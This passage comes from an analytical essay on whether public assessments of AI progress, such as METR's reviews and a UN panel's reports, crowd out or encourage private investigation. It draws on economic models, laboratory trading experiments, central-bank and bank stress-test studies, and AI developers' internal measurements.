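
The middle columns of the table may matter more than the total. Without a monitor, the parties err in different directions and the average decision is correct, but with a monitor at τ = 5 they all make the same mistake. Outsiders might suffer little harm if one developer underestimates the pace of progress while another overestimates it, but they could be badly exposed if the whole industry underestimates it at once. If only the error of the average hurts outsiders, again with a weight of 2, the monitor has to reach a precision of 20 before it is better than none. With only four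 or five leading developers, private errors would not cancel out as completely, so some of the shared error would exist even without a monitor.

### Publishing without knowing the costs

A monitor can't observe how much investigation costs other parties. In 2022, Ui derived how precise the monitor's public information should be under two standards. Optimal disclosure is the precision that maximizes welfare when the monitor knows those costs. Robust disclosure is the precision that maximizes welfare under the worst costs the parties might have, provided that each further unit of investigation costs at least as much as the one before.

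In the beauty contest, a perfectly precise public estimate is optimal under any such costs, even if some improvements short of perfect precision do harm. Under the robust standard, every improvement raises welfare in the worst case. This is because, for a given amount of research and a given cost of the last unit, the total cost is highest when every earlier unit costs as much as the last. The worst case is therefore a constant cost per unit, and with constant costs public information always helps in the beauty contest.

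In the example's worst case, research is so expensive that nobody does any. Everyone then depends on the monitor, so any improvement in it helps. This is still true when outsiders are included, because Ui's condition for robust full disclosure holds for any positive weight on error.

This argument for publishing is limited because it guards against the possibility that nobody else is investigating, but barely applies to a monitor that causes others to stop. At a weight of 2 and a known cost of 0.01, a monitor stuck at τ = 3 raises the total loss from 0.30 to 0.36. Under the robust standard, raising τ from zero to 3 would still count as an improvement. Ui also assumes that public precision is free and has no upper limit, but in the spring of 2026 METR had trouble measuring the best models at all.

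### Waste and safety in AI evaluation

Duplicating AI evaluations would take a lot of people's time. If twenty governments and investors had each commissioned their own version of METR's review of Anthropic, the reviews would have taken ten years of expert time, and Anthropic's staff would have given about 300 interviews. Few people can do this work, and most of them would have been finding out the same thing.

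Some private investigation is meant to gain at other people's expense, not to improve anyone's decisions. Hirshleifer (1971) pointed out that such information can be worth paying for even if it has no value to society. An investor who learns a week early that a company's research has sped up can buy shares from someone who doesn't know. Finding this out may have been costly, but it only moved money from the seller to the investor. Glazer (2008), in *Crowding Out Wasteful Activities by Wasteful Activities*, applied this idea to public policy, using the example of sellers who study how much their customers would be willing to pay. A government that publishes some of this information can raise welfare just by making the sellers' own data collection less worthwhile. Published figures on AI progress could have the same effect by making investigation less worthwhile for investors, and for developers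 that study their rivals only to time a product launch.

The savings come with a further benefit if acting together is valuable in itself. In a joint slowdown, for example, each developer that takes part makes slowing down easier for the rest. In the beauty contest, by contrast, matching others is only a way of beating them. If society's loss is the sum of each party's squared distance from its ideal action and its research costs, the constant-cost example gives a loss of 0.20 at τ = 0, 0.11 at τ = 3 and 0.05 at τ = 5. At τ = 5 the parties know less about the pace of progress, but the benefit of moving together is several times larger than the harm from knowing less.

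However, the people most exposed to a wrong estimate mostly don't decide how much to investigate. A developer sets its evaluation budget according to its own losses. Nobody has measured how much larger everyone else's losses would be, so the weight of 2 is only an illustration. But a weight below 1 would mean that outsiders have a smaller stake in AI progress than seems plausible, given that AI developers themselves warn of catastrophe.

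The models may also overstate the monitor's benefits by treating its precision as given. Vives, in *Endogenous Public Information and Welfare in Market Games*, recalls a paradox from Morris and Shin's later work, in which a central bank makes aggregate statistics less reliable by publishing them. People rely less on their own information, so their actions reveal less of it. The UN panel would likewise have less research to compile if its reports led others to stop investigating.

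Two other features of AI could change the answer in either direction. First, parties in the basic model react to the average behavior of the others, whereas an AI developer watches particular rivals. Murayama (2025), in *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information*, showed that in such networks public information reduces welfare only if the parties' exposure to one another differs in certain ways. Some parties then lose when their neighbors learn what everyone else knows. Second, a slowdown might work only if enough developers join. Szkup and Trevino found that in games with such a threshold, the effect of public information on welfare depends on what people believed beforehand. An announcement that AI is accelerating could lead an undecided industry to slow down but have no effect on one that had already decided.

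The examples suggest that the danger is greatest at intermediate precision, when a monitor is good enough to make people stop investigating but not as good as the investigations it replaces. At a precision of zero, the monitor displaces nothing, and at a precision of 10, it supplies everything the parties would have found out themselves, so they save the whole cost of investigating. A government without an evaluation institute does almost no investigation that a monitor could displace, so it gains from nearly any honest one. The greater concern is a developer or independent laboratory that would have known more than METR does but stopped investigating because METR's figure seemed good enough.

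## When a public assessment encourages private investigation

In almost all the cases so far, a better public estimate led people to investigate less. It can also lead them to investigate more, but this depends on something the crowding-out models omitted, such as an opponent who learns from the investigator's actions, or a decision that a little evidence can't change.

### A trader who knows more than the market

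Aoyagi's *The Crowding-in Effect of Public Information on Private Information Acquisition* studies a single well-informed trader who buys and sells a company's shares through market makers, firms that quote prices and trade with anyone. The market makers can't tell the informed trader's orders from those of people who trade for unrelated reasons, so they raise the price when total buying is heavy and lower it when total selling is heavy. The informed trader's orders therefore move the price against the trader, and they move it further when the market makers believe the trader is better informed.

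A public estimate of the company's value gives the market makers part of the trader's information, which makes private research less valuable. But the market makers also rely less on orders to judge the company's value, so they change the price less in response to each order. The trader can then buy or sell more before the price moves much, which makes private research more valuable.

With τ for the precision of everything publicly known and x for the trader's private precision, Aoyagi's formula for the trader's expected profit before research costs becomes

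expected profit = (σ/2) · √( x / (τ(τ + x)) )

where σ measures the typical size of the unrelated orders. One more unit of private precision adds

(σ/4) · √( τ / (x(τ + x)³) )

A better public estimate encourages private research as long as the trader's own estimate (precision x) is more than twice as precise as everything publicly known (precision τ). Once x is less than 2τ, a better public estimate reduces private research. In the following example, each unit of private precision costs the same, and that cost is set so that private research peaks at 10 units.

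| Public precision τ | Private precision x | Profit after research costs (τ = 1 is 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 100 |
| 2 | 9.3 | 65 |
| 5 | 10.0 | 34 |
| 10 | 9.3 | 18 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 8 |

The trader does 20% more research at τ = 5 than at τ = 1 but makes only a third as much profit. If the trader also had to pay a fixed cost to do any research, the better public estimate could end the research even in the range where the formula shows it increasing. Aoyagi notes that crowding in doesn't appear in similar models where a trader learns either everything or nothing.

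The effect also weakens as the number of informed traders grows, because each then worries less about moving the price. It is stronger when market makers can't observe how much research the trader has bought. Evidence from real stock markets is mixed. Aoyagi lists five studies that fit crowding out and four that found the opposite.

The closest match in AI is a large fund that invests in AI companies. If METR's figures made share prices less sensitive to the fund's orders, the fund might pay for more research of its own. Some of that research would only move money from one investor to another, as Hirshleifer warned, although prices in Aoyagi's model become more accurate. A health ministry has no such reason to investigate, since it loses nothing when others guess what it knows. This is speculation, but a developer might have such a reason if its rivals treat its chip orders as a clue to what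 it has found.

### When a little information is worthless

Suppose a government must either license advanced AI models or leave them alone, and it leans towards leaving them alone. A small study that could only reduce its confidence from 70% to 60% has no value to the government, which would make the same choice either way. Radner and Stiglitz showed in 1984 that the first small amount of information is often worthless in this sense. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, explains why this happens when there are only a few options. Each option is best over a range of beliefs, so evidence that leaves a person within the same range doesn't change their choice.

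*Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) points out that people in this position buy either a substantial amount of information or none. A small rise in the price can make them stop buying altogether.

The models of crowding out avoid this problem, partly because each party chooses a number, such as a planned rate of progress, and even weak evidence shifts the best number a little. The way those models measure information also matters. According to Chade and Schlee, when errors follow a bell curve and the amount of information is measured by precision, even the first small amount is quite informative.

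A buyer facing a yes-or-no decision can also avoid the problem by choosing the right kind of study. Whitmeyer proved that even the smallest amount of information has some value if the buyer can choose the most useful kind of study that provides that amount. For the government, this study could be a cheap search for one alarming capability, which would usually find nothing but would settle the question if it found something.

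### The promise of more information later

A small study can also become worthwhile if more evidence is on its way. The study might not change the decision by itself, but it might do so together with the later evidence.

*Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?* (Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues, 2023) tested this in the laboratory with 72 students in Guatemala and 84 in the United States. In each round, a student guessed whether a jar was red or blue, which were equally likely. The jar held 100 balls, 60 of its colour and 40 of the other. The student saw four random draws for free and could buy up to five more, at a price per ball that varied randomly between 0 and 100 experimental dollars. If the computer picked that round for payment, a correct guess paid 700 experimental dollars more than a wrong one, or about 17.50 US dollars in the American sessions.

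The researchers varied when the free draws arrived. Some students saw all four before deciding how many balls to buy, some saw two before and two after, and some saw all four after.

A student who has seen two red balls and no blue ones should be 69% sure the jar is red. If no free draws remain, the student needs three blue balls in a row to switch to blue, so buying only one or two is pointless. If two free draws remain, a single purchased ball can matter, because it and the two free ones might all be blue. The researchers' calculated values imply that a student who cares only about average winnings should pay up to about 15 per ball when two free draws remain, but only about 6 when none do.

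The opposite is true for a student with no lean. One purchased ball is enough to tip the guess, so it is worth 70 if no more draws are coming. It is worth only 24 if four free draws are coming, because those draws will probably tip the guess anyway.

The students' choices moved in the predicted directions. The table gives the results for all 156 students in their first 24 rounds.

| Student's belief when buying | Free draws still to come | Share of decisions to buy | Average balls bought |
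|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly split | 0 | 74.7% | 1.73 |
| Evenly split | 2 | 66.1% | 1.55 |
| Evenly split | 4 | 54.7% | 1.35 |
| 69% sure | 0 | 34.5% | 0.85 |
| 69% sure | 2 | 53.5% | 1.17 |

The American students later played all three versions, so the researchers could compare each student's choices across them. In this comparison, the effect on students who leaned one way was smaller. The promise of two more draws raised the share of decisions to buy from 31% to 41%, and the number of balls by 16%.

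The students also bought evidence far more often than the theory predicted. When they were 69% sure and no more evidence was coming, they bought it in 34.5% of decisions, compared with a predicted 4% or so. People evidently see some value in weak evidence even when it can't change their choice, so a promise of more evidence may increase investigation by less than the theory implies.

The extra purchases did not make the students who leaned one way noticeably more accurate. They guessed correctly 72.9% of the time when draws were still to come and 71.2% when none were, and the difference could easily be chance. The theory had predicted no improvement, because a person who sees the free evidence first can still buy more if it is worth buying. Aycinena and colleagues suggest that the extra effort could still help other people in a group such as a jury. Similarly, a small AI study commissioned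 ahead of a monitor's report might help its buyer little but give everyone else something to compare the report with, provided that the buyer publishes it.

The UN panel's annual report has the timing that this effect requires, since governments know roughly when the next one is due. The coming report gives a ministry more reason to pay for a small study of its own if the ministry already leans one way on licensing and has to commission the study before the report appears. An undecided ministry has less reason to do so, and a ministry that can wait for the report probably will. A known publication date isn't enough to encourage investigation, because parties in the model of Colombo and colleagues also buy their research before they see the public estimate, but buy less when it improves.

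Financial traders have another reason to investigate before a scheduled announcement, because they can profit by working out its contents early and trading before everyone else knows them. Aoyagi cites an older model in which public disclosure encourages private research for this reason. A monitor's scheduled announcements could likewise lead more people to try to predict its figure, without learning anything about AI that they wouldn't soon learn from the figure itself.

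### Cheaper work

A monitor that publishes its methods, tasks and data can reduce the cost of private investigation. In the constant-cost example with α = 0.5, a monitor with a precision of 3 reduced each party's private precision from 10 to 4. If the published materials also halved the cost of private precision, each party's private precision would rise to 8.1. A cost reduction of about 41% would be enough to return each party's total precision to 10, its level without a monitor.

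The jar experiment supports the first step of this argument, that people investigate more when it costs less. The price of a ball was random, so the researchers could isolate its effect. Each reduction of 10 experimental dollars raised the chance that a student bought any balls by 6 to 7 percentage points. There are individual cases in AI, such as ErnestScribbler's recalculation of METR's trend, but no study appears to have measured how much private work such releases produce.

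The calculation also assumes that errors in private studies are unrelated to the monitor's errors, which isn't true when those studies reuse the monitor's tasks. Making checking easier therefore increases the amount of private work more than it increases independent knowledge.

### Answers that raise new questions

A public answer to one question can make another question more worth investigating. *When are signals complements or substitutes?* (Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer, 2013) defines two signals as complements if, whatever decision a person faces, having either one makes the other more valuable, and as substitutes if it makes the other less valuable.

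For many pairs of signals, whether they are substitutes or complements depends on the decision. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) gives an example in which either of two signals fully answers one question, but answering a second question requires both. Someone who mainly needs the first answer gains little from a second signal, while someone who mainly needs the second answer gains little from just one. AI evaluations can have the same structure. A test of whether a model can plan a cyber attack and a test of whether its safeguards would stop it from helping are most useful together, because the danger depends on both.

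Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) proved a more general rule in *All Substitution Is Local* for a person choosing among a limited number of actions. If none of a source's possible results would change the person's decision, that source can't reduce the value of another, and may increase it.

Their worked example has three possible states of the world, an action suited to each, and two sources of information. In AI policy, the actions might be to restrict the use of AI in cyber security, restrict it in biology, or do neither. A public report gives evidence on whether the danger lies in cyber security, and a ministry could pay for a private study of biology. The value of that study depends heavily on what the ministry believes beforehand.

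| Belief: cyber / biology / neither | Effect of the public report on the value of the private study |
|---|---|
| 9% / 18% / 73% | Rises by 25% |
| 25% / 17% / 58% | Rises by 125% |
| 42% / 42% / 17% | Falls by 96% |

In the top row, the report can't change the decision, but it can leave biology as the main remaining worry by making cyber danger seem less likely. In the middle row, the report could lead the ministry to restrict cyber uses and the study could lead it to restrict biological ones, which are separate choices. In the bottom row, the ministry is fairly sure that it must restrict one of the two and only has to decide which, so the cyber report settles most of what the biology study would have settled. One investigation can therefore reduce the need for another on a different subject if both inform the same decision.

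Shah and colleagues say they have no general rule yet for when sources that bear on different choices complement each other. Their results also do not carry over directly to decisions on a continuous scale, such as the planned rate of progress in the earlier models. Their model also has a single decision-maker with no rivals to match.

### A test for a given publication

Three questions help to predict whether a publication will replace private investigation or encourage it.

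| Question | Likely to replace private work | Likely to encourage it |
|---|---|---|
| Does it answer the question that the reader's decision depends on? | Yes | No, but it makes that question more pressing |
| Is it a verdict or raw material? | A figure that readers can't take apart | Tasks, data and methods that they can reuse |
| Does it appear before or after readers must decide how much to investigate? | Before, so that they can read it and stop | After, if they know it is coming and already lean one way |

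The first question usually matters most, because even easily obtained data is of little use to a reader who has nothing left to decide. The timing can either encourage or discourage private investigation, as the evenly split students showed.

METR's assessment of Anthropic looks likely to replace private research for an investor who wants to know how fast the company is improving its models. It gives a single central estimate, most of the strongest evidence is redacted, and the investor can read it before paying for any research. METR's data on individual tasks, by contrast, are raw material for private analysis. The UN panel's annual report gives governments conclusions about civilian AI but leaves out military uses. It could make a private study of military AI more worthwhile for a defence ministry by narrowing down what remains unknown, unless the ministry is only deciding whether to worry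 about civilian or military AI.

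## Evidence from experimental markets, central banks and bank stress tests

Central banks and bank supervisors have published trusted estimates for decades, and economists have studied how markets and analysts responded. Economists have also recreated the situation in laboratory experiments, where they can count every private signal that participants buy.

### How openness could make a market predict worse

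Central banks have become much more open about their plans since the 1990s, partly because they hoped to surprise markets less often. *Central Bank Transparency and the Crowding Out of Private Information in Financial Markets* (Kool, Middeldorp and Rosenkranz, 2011) showed how this openness could backfire. In its model, traders buy and sell an asset whose payout depends on the interest rate that the central bank will set. Each trader can pay a fixed price for a private signal about that rate. Those who don't can still learn something from the asset's market price, because better-informed traders push it towards the asset's true value. Random changes in the asset's supply also move the price, so it reveals only part of what the better-informed traders know.

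Traders keep buying the signal until one more buyer would gain nothing from it. This happens when

τ + precision of what the price reveals = x / (e^(2k/r) − 1)

where x is the precision of the private signal, k is its price and r is the traders' tolerance for risk. The central bank's announcements affect nothing on the right-hand side, so each unit of precision they add to τ removes one unit from what the price reveals. A trader who buys no signal ends up knowing exactly as much as before. But fewer traders now have a signal of their own, so the average trader knows less and the price becomes less accurate.

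The following example sets x and k at 0.5, r at 2 and the variance of supply at 2.

| Public precision τ | Share of traders who buy the signal | Typical error of the market price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 100% | 1.19 |
| 0.50 | 74% | 1.24 |
| 0.70 | 38% | 1.34 |
| 0.78 | 0% | 1.45 |
| 1.05 | 0% | 1.19 |

Once traders start to drop out, public information has to become almost four times as precise before the price is as accurate as it was.

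In the model of Colombo and colleagues, better public information leaves people knowing less only if they want to match one another. These traders have no such wish, but better public information still makes the market price a less accurate prediction. Svensson replied to Morris and Shin that public information rarely does harm unless it is much less precise than private information. That doesn't hold here, because at τ = 0.70 the public information is already more precise than any trader's private signal, and improving it further still makes the price less accurate. Kool and colleagues concluded that a central bank with moderately precise information should disclose less than it knows.

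### The Utrecht experiment

Middeldorp and Rosenkranz (2011), in *Central Bank Transparency and the Crowding Out of Private Information*, tested this model in a laboratory market, mostly with students at Utrecht University. They ran six sessions, each with 16 to 20 traders and 25 periods. In every period, traders received cash and about 60 units of an asset whose payout varied around 200, with a standard deviation of 70. Everyone saw a free public signal about the payout, with a standard deviation of 1, 5, 10, 30 or 90 depending on the period. Traders could also pay 120 units of experimental money, about 1% of the expected value of their assets, for a private signal with a standard deviation of 40. They then traded for 150 seconds and learned the true payout.

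The researchers based many of these numbers on real markets. For example, the private signal was about as accurate as professional forecasts of the main US interest rate a year ahead, and its price reflected the running costs of bond funds. The computer combined each trader's signals correctly, so traders didn't have to work out how much weight to give each one.

The table leaves out the first five periods of each session, when the traders were still learning.

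| Standard deviation of the public signal | Share of traders who bought the private signal (median) | Average error of the market price | Expected error using public information alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 69% | 35.0 | 44.1 |
| 30 | 53% | 15.7 | 22.0 |
| 10 | 19% | 19.1 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 20% | 12.1 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 8% | 9.7 | 0.8 |

The traders clearly bought less private information when the public information was better, but they still bought more than the theory predicts, as the students in the jar experiment did. Even when the public signal was most precise, about one trader in twelve paid for a private signal 40 times rougher than the free public one.

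The price became much more accurate from one end of the range to the other. Its average error rose only when the standard deviation of the public signal fell from 30 to 10, and then by about a fifth. The share of buyers also fell most sharply at that step.

This increase is weak evidence. Across all six sessions, it was well within what chance could produce. It became statistically significant when Middeldorp and Rosenkranz left out the first session, the only one in which errors hadn't risen. In the last three sessions, which had more experienced traders, it was significant on one of their two measures of the market price but not on the other. The researchers argue that larger groups of experienced traders are closer to a real market. That is reasonable, but leaving out the only session without an increase would strengthen almost any result.

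The market price, which is supposed to combine what all traders know, became less accurate even though individual traders knew no less. When the public signal had a standard deviation of 30, a trader who bought the private signal could expect an error of about 18. When the standard deviation was 10, a trader who bought nothing could expect an error of 7.9. At that point, the public signal alone was a better guide to the payout than the market price.

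### Relying too much on what everyone has seen

A second experiment suggests that a public signal can make prices less accurate even if traders still have plenty of private information. In *Overweighting of public information in financial markets* (Ruiz-Buforn, Camacho-Cuena and colleagues, 2020), 118 students in Castellón, Spain, traded an asset that paid either 0 or 10. Most markets had 15 traders, and every market lasted three minutes. Traders could buy as many private signals as they could afford at 4 units each. Each signal was right 80% of the time.

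The researchers ran 20 markets in each of four versions. One version had no free signal. In two others, everyone saw the same free signal and knew that the others saw it too. The signal was right 80% of the time in one of these versions and 70% in the other. In the last version, everyone also saw the same free signal, which was right 80% of the time, but nobody knew that the others had received the same one.

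All three kinds of free signal reduced private purchases. The price ended up almost 90% accurate with no free signal, missing the payout by little more than a tenth of the range from 0 to 10. Accuracy was about 70% with a public signal that was right 80% of the time, and about 80% with the weaker public signal.

Prices were less accurate when traders knew that everyone had seen the same free signal, and the drop in private purchases doesn't explain this. In almost every market, the private signals that traders did buy would together have been enough to identify the payout. When traders didn't know that they shared the free signal, they bought even fewer private signals, yet prices were about as accurate as with no free signal. Ruiz-Buforn and colleagues suggest that when traders knew the signal was shared, informed traders made offers close to what they expected uninformed traders to accept,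 which kept the price near the public signal. With the stronger public signal, this happened even in markets where the signal was right.

The formula for the weight on public information predicts a similar effect when people want to match one another, but this experiment didn't reward matching. According to Ruiz-Buforn and colleagues, people also rely too heavily on the public signal in experiments that do reward matching, though less than the theory predicts.

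Traders bought fewer private signals when the public signal was right 70% of the time than when it was right 80% of the time, the opposite of what the simpler models of crowding out predict. Ruiz-Buforn and colleagues think traders may have bought signals partly to know more than their rivals.

Investigating also didn't pay very well. Traders who bought no signals earned more than average in every version. Those who bought two also did well, but in the version with no free signal, traders who bought three or more didn't recover the cost.

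Ruiz-Buforn and colleagues found that the best way to release information would be to give it to each investor privately, but they admit that this is unrealistic. An AI monitor would have to send the same briefing to many governments and companies without telling any of them about the others, and they would soon find out.

### When central banks became more open

Outside the laboratory, predictions have mostly improved as central banks have become more open. Middeldorp (2011) reviewed the evidence in *Central Bank Transparency, the Accuracy of Professional Forecasts, and Interest Rate Volatility*. Swanson, for instance, found that as the US Federal Reserve reformed its communication, interest rates moved less in response to its decisions and private forecasts of those rates became more accurate. After Norway's central bank began publishing forecasts of its own interest rate, markets became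 less volatile on the days it announced decisions.

Most of these studies compared the years before and after a reform in a few rich countries, where other things may have changed at the same time. Middeldorp instead followed 24 rich and poor countries from 1998 to 2005, using an index of central bank openness. A central bank can score up to 15 points, depending on which kinds of information it publishes, such as its goals, forecasts and reasons for its decisions. In 2005, India scored 2 and New Zealand 13.5. Greater openness was associated with less volatile interest rates and more accurate forecasts of rates three months ahead. Forecasts twelve months ahead didn't improve significantly.

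These results are consistent with the Utrecht experiment, in which the price also became more accurate over most of the range. They also leave open the possibility of crowding out, because Middeldorp measured how accurate the forecasters were, not how much research they did. In the earlier example with rising costs, people investigated less as the monitor improved, but with a good enough monitor they still knew more in total.

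Studies of disagreement among forecasters are harder to interpret, because forecasts can converge either when everyone has learned more or when everyone has copied the same source. Ehrmann, Eijffinger and Fratzscher found that professional forecasts moved closer together in twelve rich countries as central banks became more open. Mariscal and Howells found the opposite for forecasts of policy at Germany's central bank and later the European Central Bank.

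Central banks also differ from AI monitors in a way that makes their experience look too encouraging. A central bank decides the interest rate that forecasters are trying to predict, so when it explains its plans, it gives them information that nobody else has. By contrast, METR doesn't decide how fast AI advances. Forecasts twelve months ahead, which openness didn't noticeably help or harm, may be a better comparison, because a central bank doesn't yet know what it will do in a year and has to estimate the state of the economy, as its readers do.

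In his doctoral thesis, *Central bank transparency, private information and the predictability of monetary policy*, Middeldorp concluded that transparency had so far helped in practice, despite what the theory and the experiment had shown. But he advised central banks to keep checking whether markets still drew on views other than the central banks' own.

### Two studies of bank stress tests

Bank stress tests are closer to AI monitoring, because the tester doesn't control what it assesses. A stress test simulates how much money a bank would lose in a severe recession and whether it would have enough capital left. The Federal Reserve first published individual banks' results in 2009, after the financial crisis. Goldstein and Sapra supported disclosure on the whole but warned that it could give traders less reason to gather information. Bank supervisors use share prices as an early sign of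 trouble, so if they publish their own findings, they might learn less from those prices.

*Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner, 2015; journal version 2017) looked for evidence that the tests crowded out private research and didn't find it. The study counted the stock analysts who published profit forecasts for each bank. After the tests began, the banks in the first round gained about four more analysts than other large banks. Those that joined in 2014 gained about one more, though the difference was only weakly significant. The analysts' forecasts didn't become noticeably less accurate. Fernandes, Igan and Pinheiro (2015) also concluded that publishing the results didn't seem to have reduced private incentives to produce information.

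Heitz and Wheeler (2021), in *Bank Stress Test Disclosures, Private Information Production, and Price Informativeness*, reached a different conclusion about smaller banks. From 2015 to 2017, banks with between $10 billion and $50 billion in assets had to run their own stress tests and publish some of the results. Compared with banks that never had to do so, they lost an average of 0.81 analysts each, or about 5% of their previous average of 16.4.

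| | Tests by the Federal Reserve | Tests by the banks themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Banks tested | At least $100 billion in assets from 2009, above $50 billion from 2014 | $10 billion to $50 billion in assets |
| Comparison group | Other banks above $10 billion | Banks below $10 billion |
| Years studied | 2006 to 2015 | 2011 to 2017 |
| Change in analysts per bank, relative to the comparison group | About +4 in the first group, +1 in the 2014 group | −0.81 |
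| Accuracy of forecasts | No clear change | No clear change |
| Disagreement between analysts | No clear change | Fell |

Most of the loss came from analysts with more than a year's forecasting experience. The analysts who stopped covering these banks averaged 12.1 years of experience, compared with 10.6 for those who stayed. At the smaller banks, those who left tended to be less experienced. The remaining analysts' forecasts at the tested banks became more alike without becoming more accurate, and the banks' share prices moved more closely with the rest of the market. Heitz and Wheeler took both changes as signs that people were producing less information about the individual banks.

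Other figures from Heitz and Wheeler's study suggest a smaller loss. Of the analysts who covered the medium-sized banks in 2014, 40% had stopped by 2017, compared with 38% at the smaller banks, which published no tests. These raw figures don't adjust for other differences between the banks, but they suggest that the disclosures affected which analysts left more than how many left. Two measures of private information based on trading also showed no significant change, though their sample was small.

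Igan (2021), discussing *Bank Stress Test Disclosures, Private Information Production, and Price Informativeness* at a Federal Reserve conference, pointed out that the medium-sized banks may already have been losing analysts before they published any stress test results. If so, part of the 5% drop might have happened anyway. Forecasts may also have become more alike because analysts now had a better common starting point.

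### Why the studies might disagree

The choice of comparison group probably explains part of the difference. When Heitz and Wheeler compared the medium-sized banks with the large ones that the Federal Reserve tested, they still estimated a loss of 0.58 analysts, but it was no longer statistically significant. This sample was much smaller, so this doesn't show that the effect is absent. The two studies also cover different periods. The first tests came just after a crisis that had focused attention on the largest banks, and that attention may have attracted analysts whether or not anyone published a test.

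A bank's size could itself affect whether analysts keep covering it. So many investors own shares in the largest banks that a brokerage has a strong reason to cover them. A medium-sized bank brings in less business, so even a small drop in the value of an analyst's work could lead the brokerage to reassign that analyst.

The disclosures also differed in content. The Federal Reserve's tests used confidential information, and its related review of banks' capital plans could limit their dividends. Analysts couldn't have run such tests themselves, but they could help clients interpret the results and predict the next ones. Medium-sized banks published their own estimates of their losses in a recession, which were closer to what experienced analysts of those banks might already have been selling. Heitz and Wheeler cite a model by Bond and Goldstein in which investors do less research when a regulator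 discloses what they were already studying, but may do more when it discloses what they can't study themselves.

Neither study tests these explanations against one another. The number of analysts is also a rough measure of investigation, because an analyst who repeats the Federal Reserve's conclusions counts as much as one who spends months checking a bank's loans.

### What carries over to AI

The finding most likely to apply to AI is that people buy less private information when they get a good estimate for free. It appeared in both trading experiments, despite their different assets, signals and prices. The size of the effect would probably be different for AI, because the traders were mostly students playing for small sums and could buy a signal in a few seconds, whereas an AI developer or government needs to hire a team to investigate.

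The result that market prices become less accurate is harder to apply to AI, because no price sums up what investigators know about the pace of progress. When a trader acts on a private signal, the price changes and everyone can learn from it. A government that studies AI in secret may reveal nothing, so others lose little directly if it stops. Academics and independent analysts who publish their work are more like the informed traders, because everyone can use their findings.

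A given loss would also matter more in AI because there are so few investigators. A bank that loses 0.81 of its 16.4 analysts still has more than 15. If only four groups outside the AI companies could repeat METR's work with human professionals, losing one would remove a quarter of the possible checks. The loss of experienced analysts may therefore be a more useful warning than the 5% drop in their total number. In AI evaluation, the people most able to notice a monitor's mistake may also have the most other work to choose from.

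Traders in the experiments also saw the true payout after every period, so they could learn how far to trust the public signal. People who forecast interest rates find out within months whether they were right. Readers of AI assessments rarely get such clear feedback.

The two stress-test studies suggest a comparison between METR's assessment of Anthropic and Anthropic's own risk report. Like the Federal Reserve, METR used confidential records that outside analysts couldn't have obtained, so its assessment might give them new information to analyze. But the Federal Reserve tested every large bank under the same conditions and published detailed results, while METR assessed a single company, and analysts can't do much with redacted evidence. Anthropic's risk report is more like a bank's own stress test.

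Researchers could measure the effect for AI much as Heitz and Wheeler did for banks. They could count independent studies of a capability before and after a monitor starts publishing estimates of it, and compare the change with the change for capabilities the monitor doesn't cover. If the monitor were METR, the comparison could be work on subjects outside its tests. Researchers would also have to record which studies collected new data and which reused METR's.

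## What developers, states and analysts stand to stop doing

Developers, states and analysts investigate AI progress for different reasons, and a public estimate can only replace work that someone was doing to get that same estimate. Counting independent studies before and after a public monitor appears could show whether their number changed, but not why.

### Developers

AI companies measure their own research largely because they have to manage it and want to know what they are getting for the money they spend on AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, describes how much the company's researchers use coding agents (AI systems that write and run code), how many experiments they run and how often the agents succeed. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile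 more than $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users' bills had reached $23,000 a day by November.

OpenAI estimated that its coding agents succeeded at 79% of tasks when monitoring training runs but only 25% when writing the code that serves models to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). A research manager can use these figures to decide which work to give to agents. METR's time horizon is less useful for that decision because it reduces performance on METR's own tasks to a single number.

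Companies also track pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026) called it an excellent research tool in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on December 4. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already published OpenAI's curve and proposed common limits that no company would cross until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Published curves may help rivals coordinate, but each company must still measure the loss of its next model.

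Other measurements are mainly for outsiders. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported the share of the company's AI research that AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic said it wanted to give the public, governments and other third parties a better view.

In *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) described how Anthropic built the first measure. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude studied how staff did the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how much of the work AI was doing. By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the research in August, up from less than 1% in February. The work was probably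 cheap for Anthropic, which already had the records and the AI, but an outsider couldn't do it without access to them.

A developer is most likely to stop taking a measurement that it has little use for and that a public monitor already appears to supply. The table below applies this test to the main examples. The last column is a judgment, because no developer appears to have said what it would stop measuring.

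| What the developer measures | Use inside the company | Could a public estimate replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Forecasting the strength of new models | No |
| Agents' success at each type of task | Deciding what to give them | No |
| Agents' dangerous actions | Protecting its own systems | No |
| Rivals' capabilities | Planning products | Largely |
| Overall acceleration compared with past years | Applying its safety policy, informing investors | Partly |
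| Division of computing power between capabilities and safety | Budgeting, but mostly of interest to outsiders | No, because outsiders lack the records |

The last row is vulnerable for a different reason. If a company loses interest in this kind of measurement, no monitor can take over. Midway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic had already published its own figures for one week in July, but nobody outside the company has confirmed them. This wasn't crowding out, because no public estimate had made the check unnecessary.

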